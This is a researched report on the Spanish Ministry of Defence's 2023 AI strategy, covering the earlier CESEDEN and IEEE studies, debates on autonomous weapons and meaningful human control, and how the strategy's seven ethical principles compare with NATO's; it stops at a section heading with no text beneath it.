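# CESEDEN, the IEEE and the Spanish Ministry of Defence's 2023 AI strategy

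## What are CESEDEN, the IEEE and the 2023 strategy?

The Strategy for the Development, Deployment and Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ministry of Defence (its Spanish title begins *Estrategia de desarrollo, implantación y uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*) guides how Spain's armed forces and defence administration develop and use AI. The Secretary of State for Defence, who directs the ministry's policy on armaments, research and information systems, issued it in 2023 as Resolution 11197/2023. The fullest official account of it is *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar y sus implicaciones* (2025), a five-page statement that the Spanish government sent to the United Nations that April. According to that statement, the strategy sets out ethical principles in line with NATO's, names the fields in which the ministry wants to use AI, and has four "pillars", or lines of work.

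Two bodies within the Spanish Ministry of Defence had published on military AI before the 2023 strategy. CESEDEN is the armed forces' centre for higher defence studies. The Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies is part of CESEDEN, and its Spanish initials, IEEE, are the same as those of the international engineers' association. Lieutenant General José María Millán Martínez, then head of the ministry's information systems centre, told a law seminar that CESEDEN had led an ethical reflection within the ministry and that the strategy took it into account (Millán Martínez, 2025, *Conferencia inaugural*). He mentioned this in only part of a sentence and did not specify which ideas the drafters used.

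### The two study centres

CESEDEN (Centro Superior de Estudios de la Defensa Nacional) is primarily a school for senior officers. Its staff college offers postgraduate programmes with two Madrid universities, the Complutense and Nebrija, according to the Ministerio de Defensa's *Memoria de la XIV legislatura* (2024), a report on the ministry's work between December 2019 and May 2023. CESEDEN also publishes the series *Documentos de Seguridad y Defensa*, which includes the Ministerio de Defensa's *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la defensa*, an early collective study from about 2019. In 2021 it published a book on the military uses of AI, automation and robotics.

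The IEEE (Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos) does research for a wider public. The ministry tasks it with analysing security, defence and conflict prevention, and with spreading "defence culture", meaning public knowledge of defence matters, above all in schools and universities. In the period covered by the ministry's report, IEEE analysts gave 348 lectures in Spain and abroad.

The IEEE reports to CESEDEN, which reports to the Defence Staff, the headquarters under Spain's most senior officer, the Chief of the Defence Staff. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 205/2024* (2024), a royal decree in Spain's official gazette, sets out the ministry's present structure and gives other parts of the ministry a role too. Under article 11, CESEDEN depends "functionally" on the directorate-general for recruitment and military teaching. This means the directorate can issue general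 instructions on teaching, coordinate how CESEDEN applies them and check the results, while CESEDEN can send back proposals and queries. Article 15 makes a division of the General Secretariat for Defence Policy responsible for proposing and coordinating the work of the ministry's study centres to spread defence culture.

The ministry has four main branches: the armed forces, the Secretary of State for Defence, the Undersecretariat (personnel and teaching) and the General Secretariat for Defence Policy. CESEDEN has ties to all of them except the Secretary of State, which produced the strategy. The decree dates from a few months after the strategy, but its preamble describes the new structure as similar to the previous one. So the studies and the strategy came from different parts of the organisation, and the decree does not require the Secretary of State's staff to consult CESEDEN on AI. If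 CESEDEN's ideas reached the strategy, it was probably because somebody asked for them or had read them.

The ministry publishes the work of both centres in its own catalogue, so it is easy to mistake that work for ministry policy. *La inteligencia artificial en la geopolítica y los conflictos* (2024), a volume of essays from the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos, carries a notice that the opinions in it are the sole responsibility of the authors. The notice is poor evidence that a writer is independent of the institution, because it is a stock formula. The ministry put almost the same words at the front of its report on the 2019–2023 legislature, which it wrote itself. Formally, though, the notice means that a recommendation in a CESEDEN or IEEE study belongs to whoever wrote it, military or civilian, and becomes policy only if an official with the power to do so adopts it.

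### A resolution with five fields and four pillars

A resolution ranks below a royal decree, which the Council of Ministers approves, and below an order signed by the minister. ESMARTCITY (2024) reported that the Council of Ministers itself approved Spain's civilian AI Strategy 2024, with €1.5 billion to spread AI through the economy and public administration. Spain's statement to the UN gives no budget for the defence strategy.

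The resolution probably carries more weight inside the ministry than its rank suggests, because the directorates under the Secretary of State have functional authority over the army, navy and air force offices that handle armaments, research and information systems. Without the strategy's text, it is harder to judge how far it binds operational commanders. In April 2025, Spain told the UN that the ministry was still drawing up norms and good practices for military AI, including a guide that might later become the basis of a ministry-wide document.

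The strategy directs the ministry's use of AI to five fields: operations, intelligence, logistics, cybersecurity and decision support. The UN statement gives little detail on each, but two officers have described such uses. In *Usos, retos y oportunidades de la inteligencia artificial en el Ejército*, an article apparently written in 2022, the army colonel Pareja Pérez expected data from vehicles, workshops and stores to let the army predict breakdowns and plan repairs before they became urgent. He also expected AI to help detect cyber incidents and find vulnerabilities. Battlefield sensors will collect far more intelligence than analysts can read, so the army wanted software to sort and combine it.

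Millán Martínez added translating foreign intelligence and searching very large sets of documents for particular items. His examples for decision support were systems that recommend a course of action to a commander, and he acknowledged that these open a debate about bias, reliability and how much people should trust them. These are the officers' examples, and the strategy may contain others.

Operations is the broadest of the five fields and the most contentious, since it can extend to choosing and attacking targets. Two terms are necessary here:

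- **International humanitarian law** is the law of armed conflict. Among other things, it obliges those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **A lethal autonomous weapon system** is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Definitions differ on whether a weapon that a person supervises, and could stop, also counts.

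The strategy's first principle commits the ministry to international humanitarian law, and Millán Martínez has said that the document keeps lethal autonomous systems out of the Spanish arsenal.

The four pillars concern the means of getting AI into use. Spain listed them for the UN in a footnote:

1. data management;
2. infrastructure for AI;
3. research, development and innovation;
4. training, recruiting and retaining talent.

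The 2024 decree suggests who would have to do the work. The information systems centre is responsible for data and computing infrastructure. It shares responsibility for innovation with the directorate-general for defence industry strategy, which plans the ministry's research policy. For talent, the fourth pillar, recruitment and teaching belong mostly to the Undersecretariat, a branch that the Secretary of State does not direct. CESEDEN could contribute to this pillar as a school. Spain also told the UN that it was working with the British, French, German and Italian staff colleges on a shared area for AI in military teaching.

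### CESTIC and the question of who wrote it

CESTIC (Centro de Sistemas y Tecnologías de la Información y las Comunicaciones) is the ministry's information systems centre. It runs the ministry's networks, protects them against attack and plans the ministry's digital transformation. The centre has the rank of a directorate-general and answers to the Secretary of State for Defence. Its director is also the ministry's chief information officer.

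CESTIC was gaining importance in the year of the strategy. In February 2023 the government argued in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023) that connectivity, information superiority and the ability to act in cyberspace had become critical for the armed forces, and that the Secretary of State's office needed a stronger structure for information systems. By that summer Millán Martínez was CESTIC's director-general. An index from the Ministerio de Defensa (2023) lists an interview with him in that role in the July–August issue of the ministry's magazine.

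The 2024 decree, in its April 2025 version, explicitly gives CESTIC several duties on AI. CESTIC represents the ministry on AI before other government departments and abroad. It supervises AI developments that affect defence, to keep them consistent with the ministry's cybersecurity standards and EU rules. It also works on joint projects with Spain's civilian AI supervision agency when the ministry's participation is needed. One of CESTIC's three subdirectorates has AI in its title.

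CESTIC is therefore the most likely author of the strategy. It reports to the official who signed the resolution, its remit includes defining the ministry's technology strategy, and its director is the officer who has described the document in public. But no available source names the drafter, and there are reasons for doubt. The decree that lists CESTIC's AI duties came after the strategy, so it may not show who wrote it in 2023. The Secretary of State also oversees research and armaments, and had already published a defence technology and innovation strategy in 2020 that, according to Pareja Pérez, treated national AI research as especially relevant to defence.

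Millán Martínez has not claimed authorship. In the lecture he called the strategy a document of "our department", meaning the ministry, and presented it as the ministry's strategic vision for acquiring, developing and using AI. A year earlier, in an article for the Revista Española de Defensa (2024), he called AI the key technology for keeping senior commanders and their staffs from being swamped with information, and asked for a single system of governance and "rigorous ethical control". The article does not mention the strategy, which is a little odd if his own centre had just written it. The evidence would fit joint drafting led by CESTIC, but also other arrangements.

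### Which text is public

General web searches do not turn up the text of Resolution 11197/2023, but it may well be in the 2023 issues of the ministry's official bulletin, the *Boletín Oficial del Ministerio de Defensa*. The ministry's technical secretariat inserts resolutions in the bulletin where appropriate and also handles requests for access to public information. Public accounts of the resolution give its number and year, but not the day or month.

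This report relies on two sources in place of the strategy's text. The UN statement is the more reliable, because it is an official document of the Spanish state and cites the resolution by number. In it, Spain attributes the principles, the fields of use and the pillars to the strategy. Much of the rest describes what the ministry was doing or intended to do in 2025, such as testing AI systems in settings different from those in which they were trained, or seeking certification from recognised bodies. Some of these commitments may come from the strategy, but the statement does not prove it.

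The other source is Millán Martínez's lecture, which is less formal but in places more specific. It is the source for both the CESEDEN connection and the exclusion of lethal autonomous weapons, neither of which appears in the UN statement. He gave the strategy two slightly different titles, and neither exactly matches the one Spain gave the UN. He was almost certainly talking about the same document, but he paraphrased loosely enough that it would be unwise to rely on his exact words.

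### The order of events

The main documents appeared in this order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2019 | CESEDEN's series carries its collective study of AI in defence |
| 2020 | The government publishes Spain's first national AI strategy, a civilian document |
| 2021 | CESEDEN publishes its book on military AI, automation and robotics; in October NATO publishes its AI strategy |
| 2023 | The Secretary of State for Defence issues Resolution 11197/2023 |
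| 2024 | The Council of Ministers approves a new civilian AI strategy; NATO revises its own |
| April 2025 | Spain describes the defence strategy to the United Nations |

The Spanish studies and NATO's strategy were both available when the 2023 text was written. An idea that appears in all three could have come from either of the other two, or from the wider international debate on which both drew.

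## What did CESEDEN and the IEEE say before 2023, and was it used?

CESEDEN and the IEEE produced two long studies of military AI before the 2023 strategy: the essay collection *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la defensa* and a book on military uses of AI that some writers date to 2019 and others to 2021. The essayists accepted AI in weapons provided that a person is always accountable for the use of force. The only evidence that the strategy's drafters used either study is one sentence by Lieutenant General Millán, which he published as a prediction in 2022 and as a fact in 2025.

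### The 2019 essays and their authors

The Ministerio de Defensa volume dates from March 2019. A copyright line in it gives 2017, which must be a mistake, since the authors were still consulting websites in October 2018. Three of the seven authors were generals in the reserve, three were university academics and one worked at the Real Instituto Elcano, a Madrid think tank. José Manuel Roldán Tudela, the army general who coordinated them, belonged to a committee of experts on new technologies that the IEEE and CESEDEN shared, and an IEEE analyst served as secretary. The authors wrote in their own names but were close to the institution.

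Juan Antonio Moliner González, a reserve air force general and deputy director of a university institute for security research, wrote the chapter on ethics. He called it a modest first attempt that offered more questions than solutions. That description is fair, as he often reports an objection without answering it. He also took the subject outside the ministry's own publications in *Aspectos éticos* (Moliner González, 2020), a paper for a workshop on the risks and opportunities for the defence sector. In it, he argued that since war has a political purpose, one of the first things to consider is whether using AI is politically suitable.

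### Sparing soldiers needless risk

In his chapter for the Ministerio de Defensa, Moliner starts from every commander's existing duty to keep casualties among the troops as low as possible. From this he derives the "principle of unnecessary risk", which holds that a commander has a moral reason to send a machine where it can clear mines, hunt submarines or fight in a city more effectively than a soldier. He also reports the argument that machines feel no anger or fear, and so should be less prone to the crimes those emotions lead people to commit in war.

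Moliner himself raises the objection that wars become easier to start when a government expects none of its soldiers to die. An operator who sees targets as pixels from thousands of kilometres away may also show less restraint. Moliner does not rebut this, which is a serious gap because the benefit he counts goes to one side's soldiers, while extra wars would also harm civilians and enemies. He still concludes that the principle justifies AI in autonomous systems, provided the conflict is just and legal.

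Critics, however, doubted that a machine could meet the duties of international humanitarian law, which require recognising when a tank crew wants to surrender or a target has lost its military value. Moliner expected research to solve some of these recognition problems. He thought proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, was perhaps the hardest duty to satisfy because it calls for moral judgement. He wrote that AI should not replace people in decisions that depend on such judgement.

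### Meaningful human control

Moliner responds to these worries by calling for meaningful human control, enough that an individual is always responsible for what a weapon does and others can verify how that person answers for it. He rejects the idea of giving robots legal personality so that they could take the blame. Punishment only makes sense for someone who can change their behaviour as a result, and a robot feels no remorse when a person goes to prison for its actions. Scientists and states must therefore remain responsible.

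This definition of control concerns who answers for an attack more than who decides on it. A commander could meet it by accepting full responsibility for launching a weapon that nobody can recall, despite having very little control over the weapon. Moliner evidently wants more than that, since he also demands human supervision of autonomous weapons, but he never says how much is enough. He notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a legal norm to define the term, once states had agreed on what "autonomy" and "autonomous weapons" mean.

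He then sorts weapons into three classes by what the person can still do.

| Class | The person | The system | Moliner's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Chooses the targets | Carries out the attack by itself | Guided munitions, fire-and-forget missiles |
| On the loop | Can change or stop the system at any time | Selects and attacks targets | Aegis and Patriot, which defend against aircraft and missiles |
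| Out of the loop | Cannot intervene, even when it seems necessary | Selects and attacks targets | Israel's Harpy 2, a munition that circles an area in search of a target |

The classes are useful, but Moliner is inconsistent about the middle one, on-the-loop systems. He calls them semi-autonomous, although he earlier adopts the US Department of Defense's 2012 definitions, under which a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can halt it. A Patriot battery working in that way is therefore autonomous by one definition and semi-autonomous by the other. The difference matters once a government promises not to use autonomous weapons.

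In all three classes, people keep some control through design and programming. Machine learning weakens that control because the algorithm keeps changing with experience, sometimes in ways its developer never intended. Engineers can test a system before it enters service, but Moliner wants them to keep testing, verifying and validating it for as long as it learns. Otherwise, its choice of targets could become unpredictable and then illegal.

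Unpredictability is also a problem for his own definition of control. He wants states and individuals to answer for the design, development and use of a "war algorithm", a term he takes from three legal scholars. If a system has learned to do something no one foresaw, it is much harder to say what the officer who deployed it did wrong.

### Could a robot behave better than a soldier?

The chapter's strongest opposing case comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks armed robots could fight more ethically than human soldiers. He proposed that a robot first check whether an attack respected international law and the rules of engagement. If it did, the robot would test the attack for effectiveness, proportionality and collateral damage, and go ahead only if the attack met every ethical constraint. He also thought robots working alongside soldiers could observe everyone's conduct and report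 violations, and that their presence alone might make people behave better.

Moliner takes this seriously and adds his own requirement that a robot built to obey must be able to abandon its mission when circumstances change, because a soldier has the right and the duty to refuse an order that is illegal or plainly immoral. He also borrows conditions from P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare: the machine should not be able to redesign itself in unexpected ways, people should be able to switch it off, and its builders should protect it from hackers.

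His doubts begin with the people who would build such machines. The promises of AI were, in 2018, still more aspiration than reality. AI researchers had no professional code like that of doctors, and Moliner did not trust industry to make up for it, given the record of tobacco and car makers. He then gives two objections of principle:

- **The epistemological objection** is that military ethics does not reduce to an algorithm. Software needs fixed rules, and fixed rules settle in advance which good gives way to another. Conscience and respect for humanity in combat cannot pass into code, "at least for now".
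- **The anthropological objection** is that robots dehumanise war by letting people shed responsibility. Once machines do the fighting, it becomes comfortable to let them decide as well. Robots would also be bad at winning over the local population, which is an essential aim of many operations.

Better AI could weaken the epistemological objection, as Moliner concedes with "for now", but it strengthens the anthropological one, because people are more tempted to hide behind a reliable robot. The anthropological objection does not by itself refute Arkin, though. If robots did kill fewer civilians, anyone opposing them on this ground would have to explain why keeping a human decision is worth the additional deaths, and Moliner does not attempt that comparison.

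The chapter describes a "human assisted neural device", a military robot that an operator controls through a neural link. It would meet the demand for a person in the loop and make responsibility clear, because a human wills every action. Critics argued that it would still be wrong to kill enemy soldiers with it, since soldiers without the technology pose no threat to an operator who is not there.

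### "For now"

Moliner concludes that meaningful human control is indispensable "de momento" (for now). He qualifies his first objection, that machines lack human intelligence and cannot show clemency, with the same phrase. Together, these passages suggest that the requirement rests at least partly on what machines could not do in 2018. A rule of that kind weakens as AI improves, and AI has improved enormously since then. Other passages point to a permanent rule, above all his demand that people keep the final decision on lethal force because of the inviolable dignity of the person. He probably held both views without separating them.

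The working group's joint conclusions in the Ministerio de Defensa volume repeat his requirement almost word for word, but without "for now". The group also went further than he did by accepting that robots might sometimes select and attack targets autonomously, on occasions still to be determined, while insisting that they should never do so against people. The conclusions leave open how this rule would apply to a tank with a crew inside.

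The group also proposed that military AI be supervised at all times. It preferred to judge the autonomy of each function rather than call a whole weapon autonomous, because a weapon's functions would rarely all be autonomous. It thought human control over the start and the phases of an offensive action was critical in cyberspace, where attacks unfold far faster than people can act.

The group still clearly wanted Spain's forces to adopt AI, on the condition that humans kept control of it. It warned that a society that chose to go slowly with AI might run greater risks when it faced others that had not.

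Félix Arteaga, the Elcano researcher, made the same point about Spain as a whole. He compared the United States, China, Russia and Israel, which he called advanced, with France, Britain, Germany and the European Union, which he called emerging. He wrote that Spain should follow the emerging group's initiatives "as soon as possible" so that it could compete in the world AI market. He thought that states without a strategy would lose sovereignty, security and influence.

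The foreign strategies Arteaga took as models were mostly economic. By his own account, the French one had no express link to defence, and Britain had no separate AI strategy for its armed forces. Spain's 2020 civilian strategy was closer to what he called for than the 2023 defence strategy was.

### What the public thought

Moliner believed that citizens should take part in the debate, and he reported a survey from 2015 by the Open Roboethics initiative, a non-governmental organisation that promotes the ethical use of robotics. Respondents were mostly hostile to lethal autonomous weapon systems:

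- 67% wanted an international ban on all types;
- 56% opposed developing and using them;
- 85% opposed using them for attack;
- 71% preferred remotely operated weapons;
- 60% would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one.

The most common reason for supporting such weapons, which 33% gave, was to protect soldiers from the physical and psychological harm of war. This is also Moliner's main justification for military AI. As for doubts, 20% did not trust the technology to be robust enough, 14% feared that it would fall into the wrong hands and 12% worried about who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

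These figures deserve little weight. Moliner does not say how many people responded or how the organisation found them, and he calls the survey a limited guide to opinion. He does not connect the results to Spain. He adds, without giving numbers, that younger people accept military AI more readily than older people, and remarks that it would be very interesting to know what political and military leaders think.

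### CESEDEN's book on military uses

Sources give different dates for the other study, *Usos militares de la inteligencia artificial, la automatización y la robótica*. *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos* (Flores Vivar, Gómez-de-Ágreda and Gómez-López, 2023) lists it as a 2019 work by seven authors, at an IEEE web address containing the year and month 2019/11. Ángel Gómez-de-Ágreda is the first of those seven, so he was dating his own work. Millán calls it a book and dates it to 2021.

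Most likely the IEEE put the study online in November 2019 and CESEDEN issued it as a book in 2021. If so, the original version predates NATO's AI strategy, published in October 2021, and cannot have drawn on it, although the book may include later revisions.

Millán attributes the book to the armed forces' joint concept development centre. Such a centre works on how the forces will operate, so the book may have been closer to military planning than the 2019 essays were. But he does not describe its recommendations, so his reference gives little indication of what the ministry might have taken from it.

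Gómez-de-Ágreda's later work is only a loose indication of the book's approach, because the book had six other authors. In 2023 Flores Vivar and colleagues, including Gómez-de-Ágreda, classified the military and malicious uses of AI by operational purpose rather than by technology. They focused mainly on influence and disinformation, and concluded that countries should prepare for unconventional scenarios.

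### One sentence, published twice

In *Algoritmos y humanismo*, a 2022 article in the army's magazine, *Ejército*, Millán wrote that the ministry had begun an ethical reflection led by CESEDEN, and that this "will be taken into account" in the AI strategy then being drafted. Three years later, in the lecture, Millán Martínez used nearly the same sentence in the past tense, saying that the reflection "was taken into account".

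The lecture reuses much of the article, so the two do not independently confirm each other, and the change of tense may report what happened or may just update an old text. The 2022 version is stronger evidence because it places CESEDEN's work during the drafting, well before anyone had a reason to give the finished strategy a respectable history. As head of CESTIC, Millán would also have been well placed to know the outcome. CESEDEN therefore probably contributed something.

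It is much less certain that the contribution came from the two studies. Millán mentions a "reflection", which could mean a committee, a seminar or an internal paper. A footnote to his 2022 sentence says that CESEDEN had "already" published *Usos militares*, which suggests that the book came before the reflection or was an early part of it. He does not cite the 2019 essays in the article or list them in the lecture's bibliography, although the bibliography includes an older work on drone swarms from the same CESEDEN series.

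Millán's 2022 article in Ejército does, however, take its distinction between ethics and morals from a paper on military ethics that Moliner wrote for the IEEE in 2018. Both men refuse to treat AI as a person, want meaningful human control, and discuss keeping AI out of decisions that require moral judgement. They also cite some of the same sources, including the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons and a writer named José A. Plaza.

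Millán may well have read Moliner's chapter, but these ideas were common in the international debate by then, and two officers who read the same newspapers and declarations could easily make the same points. Moliner's chapter overlaps with Millán's article, but the overlap may not extend to the strategy.

"Taken into account" is also a weak phrase, because drafters can do this by copying a principle from a paper or by reading the paper and deciding not to use it. Showing influence would require the text of the reflection, or a draft that changed after CESEDEN commented on it.

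The Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos published its volume on AI, geopolitics and conflict in June 2024, too late to influence the strategy. Gómez-de-Ágreda contributed a chapter on defence AI in South Korea and Japan. The other chapters that Millán Martínez lists in his lecture's bibliography are about space, crisis management and using big data to analyse world politics. Judging by their titles, none deals with the ministry's own AI policy.

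## What are the strategy's ethical principles, and how much comes from NATO?

The strategy has seven ethical principles. Six follow NATO's principles of responsible use, in the same order and often in nearly the same words. Spain added the other, privacy. It described each principle to the UN in a sentence or two.

### What each principle requires

The principles cover AI applications generally, so it is fair to test them on an ordinary system. One example would be army software that reads engine data and repair records from trucks and predicts which ones are about to break down. The Spanish Ministry of Defence (2022) described similar projects. One of them, SOPRENE, ran from 2018 to 2020 and used neural networks to plan the maintenance of navy ships according to their condition. The ministry was also preparing contracts for AI to help maintain land vehicles.

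Legality is the commitment to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law. For the truck software, that mostly means ordinary rules on contracts and data. Under Article 36 of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must also determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Pérez García (2025), in *Aspectos jurídicos del uso de la inteligencia artificial (IA)*, cites this duty among the existing laws that military AI has to respect. The truck software probably would not need this check, but a version that picked out enemy trucks for a missile would.

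The principle of human responsibility and accountability requires any AI system to allow clear human supervision, so that the ministry can establish who was responsible for what. The head of a workshop should be able to see the software's predictions and overrule them. If the software predicts that a truck is sound and its brakes then fail, an investigator should be able to find out who accepted the prediction. Spain also wants a clear record of what people did alongside the AI, which here would include the mechanic's decision as well as the software's output.

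Intelligibility and traceability require a system to be understandable to "relevant personnel" and its methods, sources and procedures to be open to audit. A mechanic would need a reason for each warning, such as a rising oil temperature, and an auditor would need to know which data and software version produced it. This is difficult with neural networks because their inner workings rarely translate into reasons a mechanic could check.

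The principle of reliability and transparency requires each system to have explicit, well-defined and bounded uses, and the ministry must test it for those uses throughout its life. If engineers trained the software on one model of truck, the army could not simply start using it on armoured vehicles. The planned tests include putting systems under heavy loads, stress and changing conditions to see how far their behaviour strays from what the ministry permits. The ministry also promises "all interested parties" enough information to understand the system in general terms. Spain did not tell the UN who counts as an interested party, but drivers and the truck's manufacturer probably do, and the public might.

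Governability requires a system to do what its designers intended. Its users must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disconnect it when it behaves in ways nobody foresaw or wanted. If a sensor update makes the software flag half the fleet overnight, someone has to notice, switch the software off and go back to servicing trucks at fixed intervals. The workshop can only go back if it has maintained its old routine.

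Bias mitigation usually means fairness to people. Esteve Domingo (2026), in *Aspectos éticos del uso de la inteligencia artificial en operaciones militares*, puts fairness first among the pillars of ethical AI and calls for algorithms that do not discriminate against their users or have unjust consequences for them. The Spanish principle is broader because it covers "errors and subjective orientations", so it also applies to the software for the trucks. If that software learned from vehicles on bases in Spain, it may keep missing the failures that desert dust causes.

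Privacy applies from the design stage to the end of a system's life. Even truck data can reveal where a soldier went and how fast. Engineers would have to decide at the start whether the software needs the driver's identity, which it almost certainly does not.

### Comparison with NATO's text

NATO has published only a summary of its 2021 strategy, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out, but the summary states all six principles. The table gives the key phrases, with Spain's in translation.

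| Principle | NATO, 2021 | Spain, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality (NATO: lawfulness) | "national and international law, including international humanitarian law and human rights law" | National and international law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international humanitarian law | Almost none |
| Human responsibility and accountability | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; "clear human responsibility shall apply" | Development and use "must allow clear human supervision" | Reworded |
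| Intelligibility and traceability (NATO: explainability and traceability) | "appropriately understandable and transparent", with "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" | "Understandable and transparent for relevant personnel", with auditable methods, sources and procedures | Lightly reworded; verification and validation left out |
| Reliability and transparency (NATO: reliability) | "explicit, well-defined use cases"; testing "across their entire life cycle" | "Explicit, well-defined and bounded" use cases; testing throughout the life cycle; information for "all interested parties" | Carried over; transparency added, certification left out |
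| Governability | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences"; steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" | The same ability; mechanisms for disconnection or deactivation | Carried over; "appropriate human-machine interaction" left out |
| Bias mitigation | Steps to "minimise any unintended bias", including in data sets | Measures to minimise "errors and subjective orientations" | Reworded |
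| Privacy | No equivalent | Respect for people's privacy from design onwards | Added |

The most significant change in wording is from NATO's "clear human responsibility" to "clear human supervision" (*supervisión humana*). NATO's wording requires a person to answer for the system, so an army could satisfy it by naming an officer who answers for the truck software but never looks at it. Spain's wording requires more of the designers, because the system must make supervision possible. However, it does not require anyone to supervise, and Spain left out NATO's call for judgement and care from the people who build and use AI. Responsibility remains in the principle's title and is the purpose of the supervision.

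Some of the smaller changes seem to come from the United States. Rodríguez (2025) writes in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial y la responsabilidad de los Estados* that the US Department of Defense was the first administration to adopt principles for military AI. Its 2020 text contained the phrases "relevant personnel" and "auditable methodologies", which NATO's summary lacks. The Spanish drafters may well have consulted both.

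What Spain left out of its principles may appear elsewhere in the strategy. Spain addressed certification and biased training data in its statement to the UN, though not under the principles. Some apparent Spanish additions may come from the unpublished part of NATO's strategy, which Spain's government would have seen because Spain is a NATO member.

### Did Spain "adopt and expand" the principles?

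Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the Chief of the Defence Staff, told the A Coruña summit on military AI in February 2026 that Spain had "adopted and expanded upon" NATO's principles. His speech is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), from the English edition of the ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa.

López Calderón's word "adopted" is fair. "Expanded" is true of privacy and transparency but ignores the omissions, so it is more accurate to say that Spain adapted NATO's list and made it slightly longer. His own examples do not show an expansion. He named legality, responsibility, accountability, explainability, traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation, which are NATO's six principles with the paired ones listed separately. He did not mention the two clearest additions, privacy and transparency to interested parties.

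NATO's lawfulness principle already covers privacy indirectly, because human rights law protects it. Listing privacy separately mainly makes it harder for a project team to forget. The promise of transparency to all interested parties goes further beyond NATO's text, which does not specify to whom a system should be transparent. A defence ministry will also find this promise harder to keep, and the difficulty of finding the strategy's own text is a discouraging sign.

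### What force do NATO's principles have?

In the same speech, López Calderón called the principles "not mere recommendations, but mandatory requirements" for any AI system within the Alliance. The Spanish original, in Revista Española de Defensa's *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de la paz* (2026), has no separate word for "mandatory" but means much the same, since it refers to requirements that any such system must meet.

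NATO's members "commit to ensuring" that their AI accords with the principles, which is a political promise rather than a legal obligation. NATO calls the principles a baseline for its members, some of which already had their own. It also states that the principles do not affect or replace existing obligations. The published summary sets no penalty for a country that falls short.

Rodríguez treats NATO's principles as ethical premises rather than binding rules. He welcomes a similar US-led declaration on military AI, which more than fifty states have joined, but warns that it should not hinder binding legal rules, which might be more effective. The laws that the lawfulness principle refers to bind Spain anyway, but the other principles bind Spanish officials only as far as the ministry's resolution does.

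### The review board and its toolkit

NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. Under the board's founding document, NATO's own organisation faces stricter rules than its members. Project leaders inside NATO must periodically assess their work against the principles, and NATO's bodies must comply with a certification standard once the board issues one. Member states may also use the board's tools, but this is expressly voluntary. López Calderón's "requirements" therefore describe NATO's own systems better than Spain's.

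The board also has to avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid AI adoption, which probably limits how demanding its standards can be. It began work on the certification standard in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to complete it by the end of that year. The planned process standard would examine how a team built and tested the truck software, without directly measuring how often the predictions were right. Spain's 2025 account of the board's work mentions a toolkit but not the standard.

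The NATO Responsible AI Assessment and Toolkit is largely American in origin. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said in autumn 2024 that his team had developed it jointly with NATO from the US version and matched it to NATO's principles. NATO's version is not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, which is public, is essentially an interactive checklist that takes officials through the law, ethics and good practice of an AI project, from design to use.

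Johnson hoped that shared procedures would let allies trust each other's systems enough to connect them. If two countries certify AI in compatible ways, one may be able to accept the other's certificate without repeating the tests. Spain's truck software could then feed into a multinational supply system without every partner examining it again.

Spanish ministry staff take part in the board's work and have publicised the practices it recommends, including the toolkit. Spain has not said that its projects must use the toolkit, or that any of them has.

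### NATO's 2024 revision

NATO revised its strategy in 2024 and kept the six principles. In the revised summary, NATO gave much more attention to generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. It wanted to use this technology as soon as possible where applicable. The revision also raised the number of intended outcomes from six to nine. These include the main elements of a system for testing AI across the Alliance, assessment templates for putting the principles into practice, and measurable steps to bring AI into members' forces through NATO's defence planning.

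The revision therefore gave Spain no reason to change its list of principles, and there is no public sign that Spain has updated the strategy. In April 2025 Spain still cited the 2023 resolution and described its principles as aligned with NATO's revised strategy too. López Calderón issued a separate vision of AI for the armed forces in March 2024. The Spanish Ministry of Defence's *Estrategia de Tecnología e Innovación para la Defensa (ETID 2026)* (2026) renewed the general defence technology strategy, which is separate from the AI strategy. At the A Coruña summit, Soraya Artiles, a senior CESTIC official, presented a strategic plan for future capabilities. The magazine gives no details of the plan, so the plan could contain changes to AI policy.

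An update would still be useful. NATO's revision distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from models that serve many purposes. The truck software has one bounded use, which engineers can test. A general-purpose language model has thousands of possible uses, many of which its users discover only after they receive it. The ministry could approve these uses one at a time, but that would be slow, and soldiers would be tempted to go ahead without approval.

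### Had Spain "hardly addressed" the ethics of defence AI?

In *Waking Up Slowly* (2024), a chapter in a Springer book on military AI, Raquel Jorge Ricart judged that Spain had "hardly addressed the ethics of defense AI" because the main debate on AI ethics left defence out. She seems not to have known of the strategy. Although her account runs to late 2023, she wrote that Spain did not yet have a "publicly available" strategy for defence AI, and she did not discuss the resolution. "Publicly available" could mean that she knew of an unpublished document, but then she would have had good reason to mention it.

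The judgement is too harsh if taken literally. The ministry had already adopted its seven principles when the chapter appeared, and Moliner's chapter on the ethics had appeared in CESEDEN's series five years earlier. Ricart herself lists dangers that Spain wanted to reduce, including opaque algorithms, threats to privacy and unpredictable behaviour in new situations.

Ricart's point about public debate was stronger, because principles that a specialist in the field could miss had not prompted much debate. She also observed that Spain's defence community had developed its thinking on AI through the EU and NATO, which is consistent with the close match between the strategy's principles and NATO's. Even privacy may have come from outside the ministry, since she describes respect for personal data as part of Spain's general approach to AI.

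## What does the strategy promise on human control, and does it rule out autonomous weapons?

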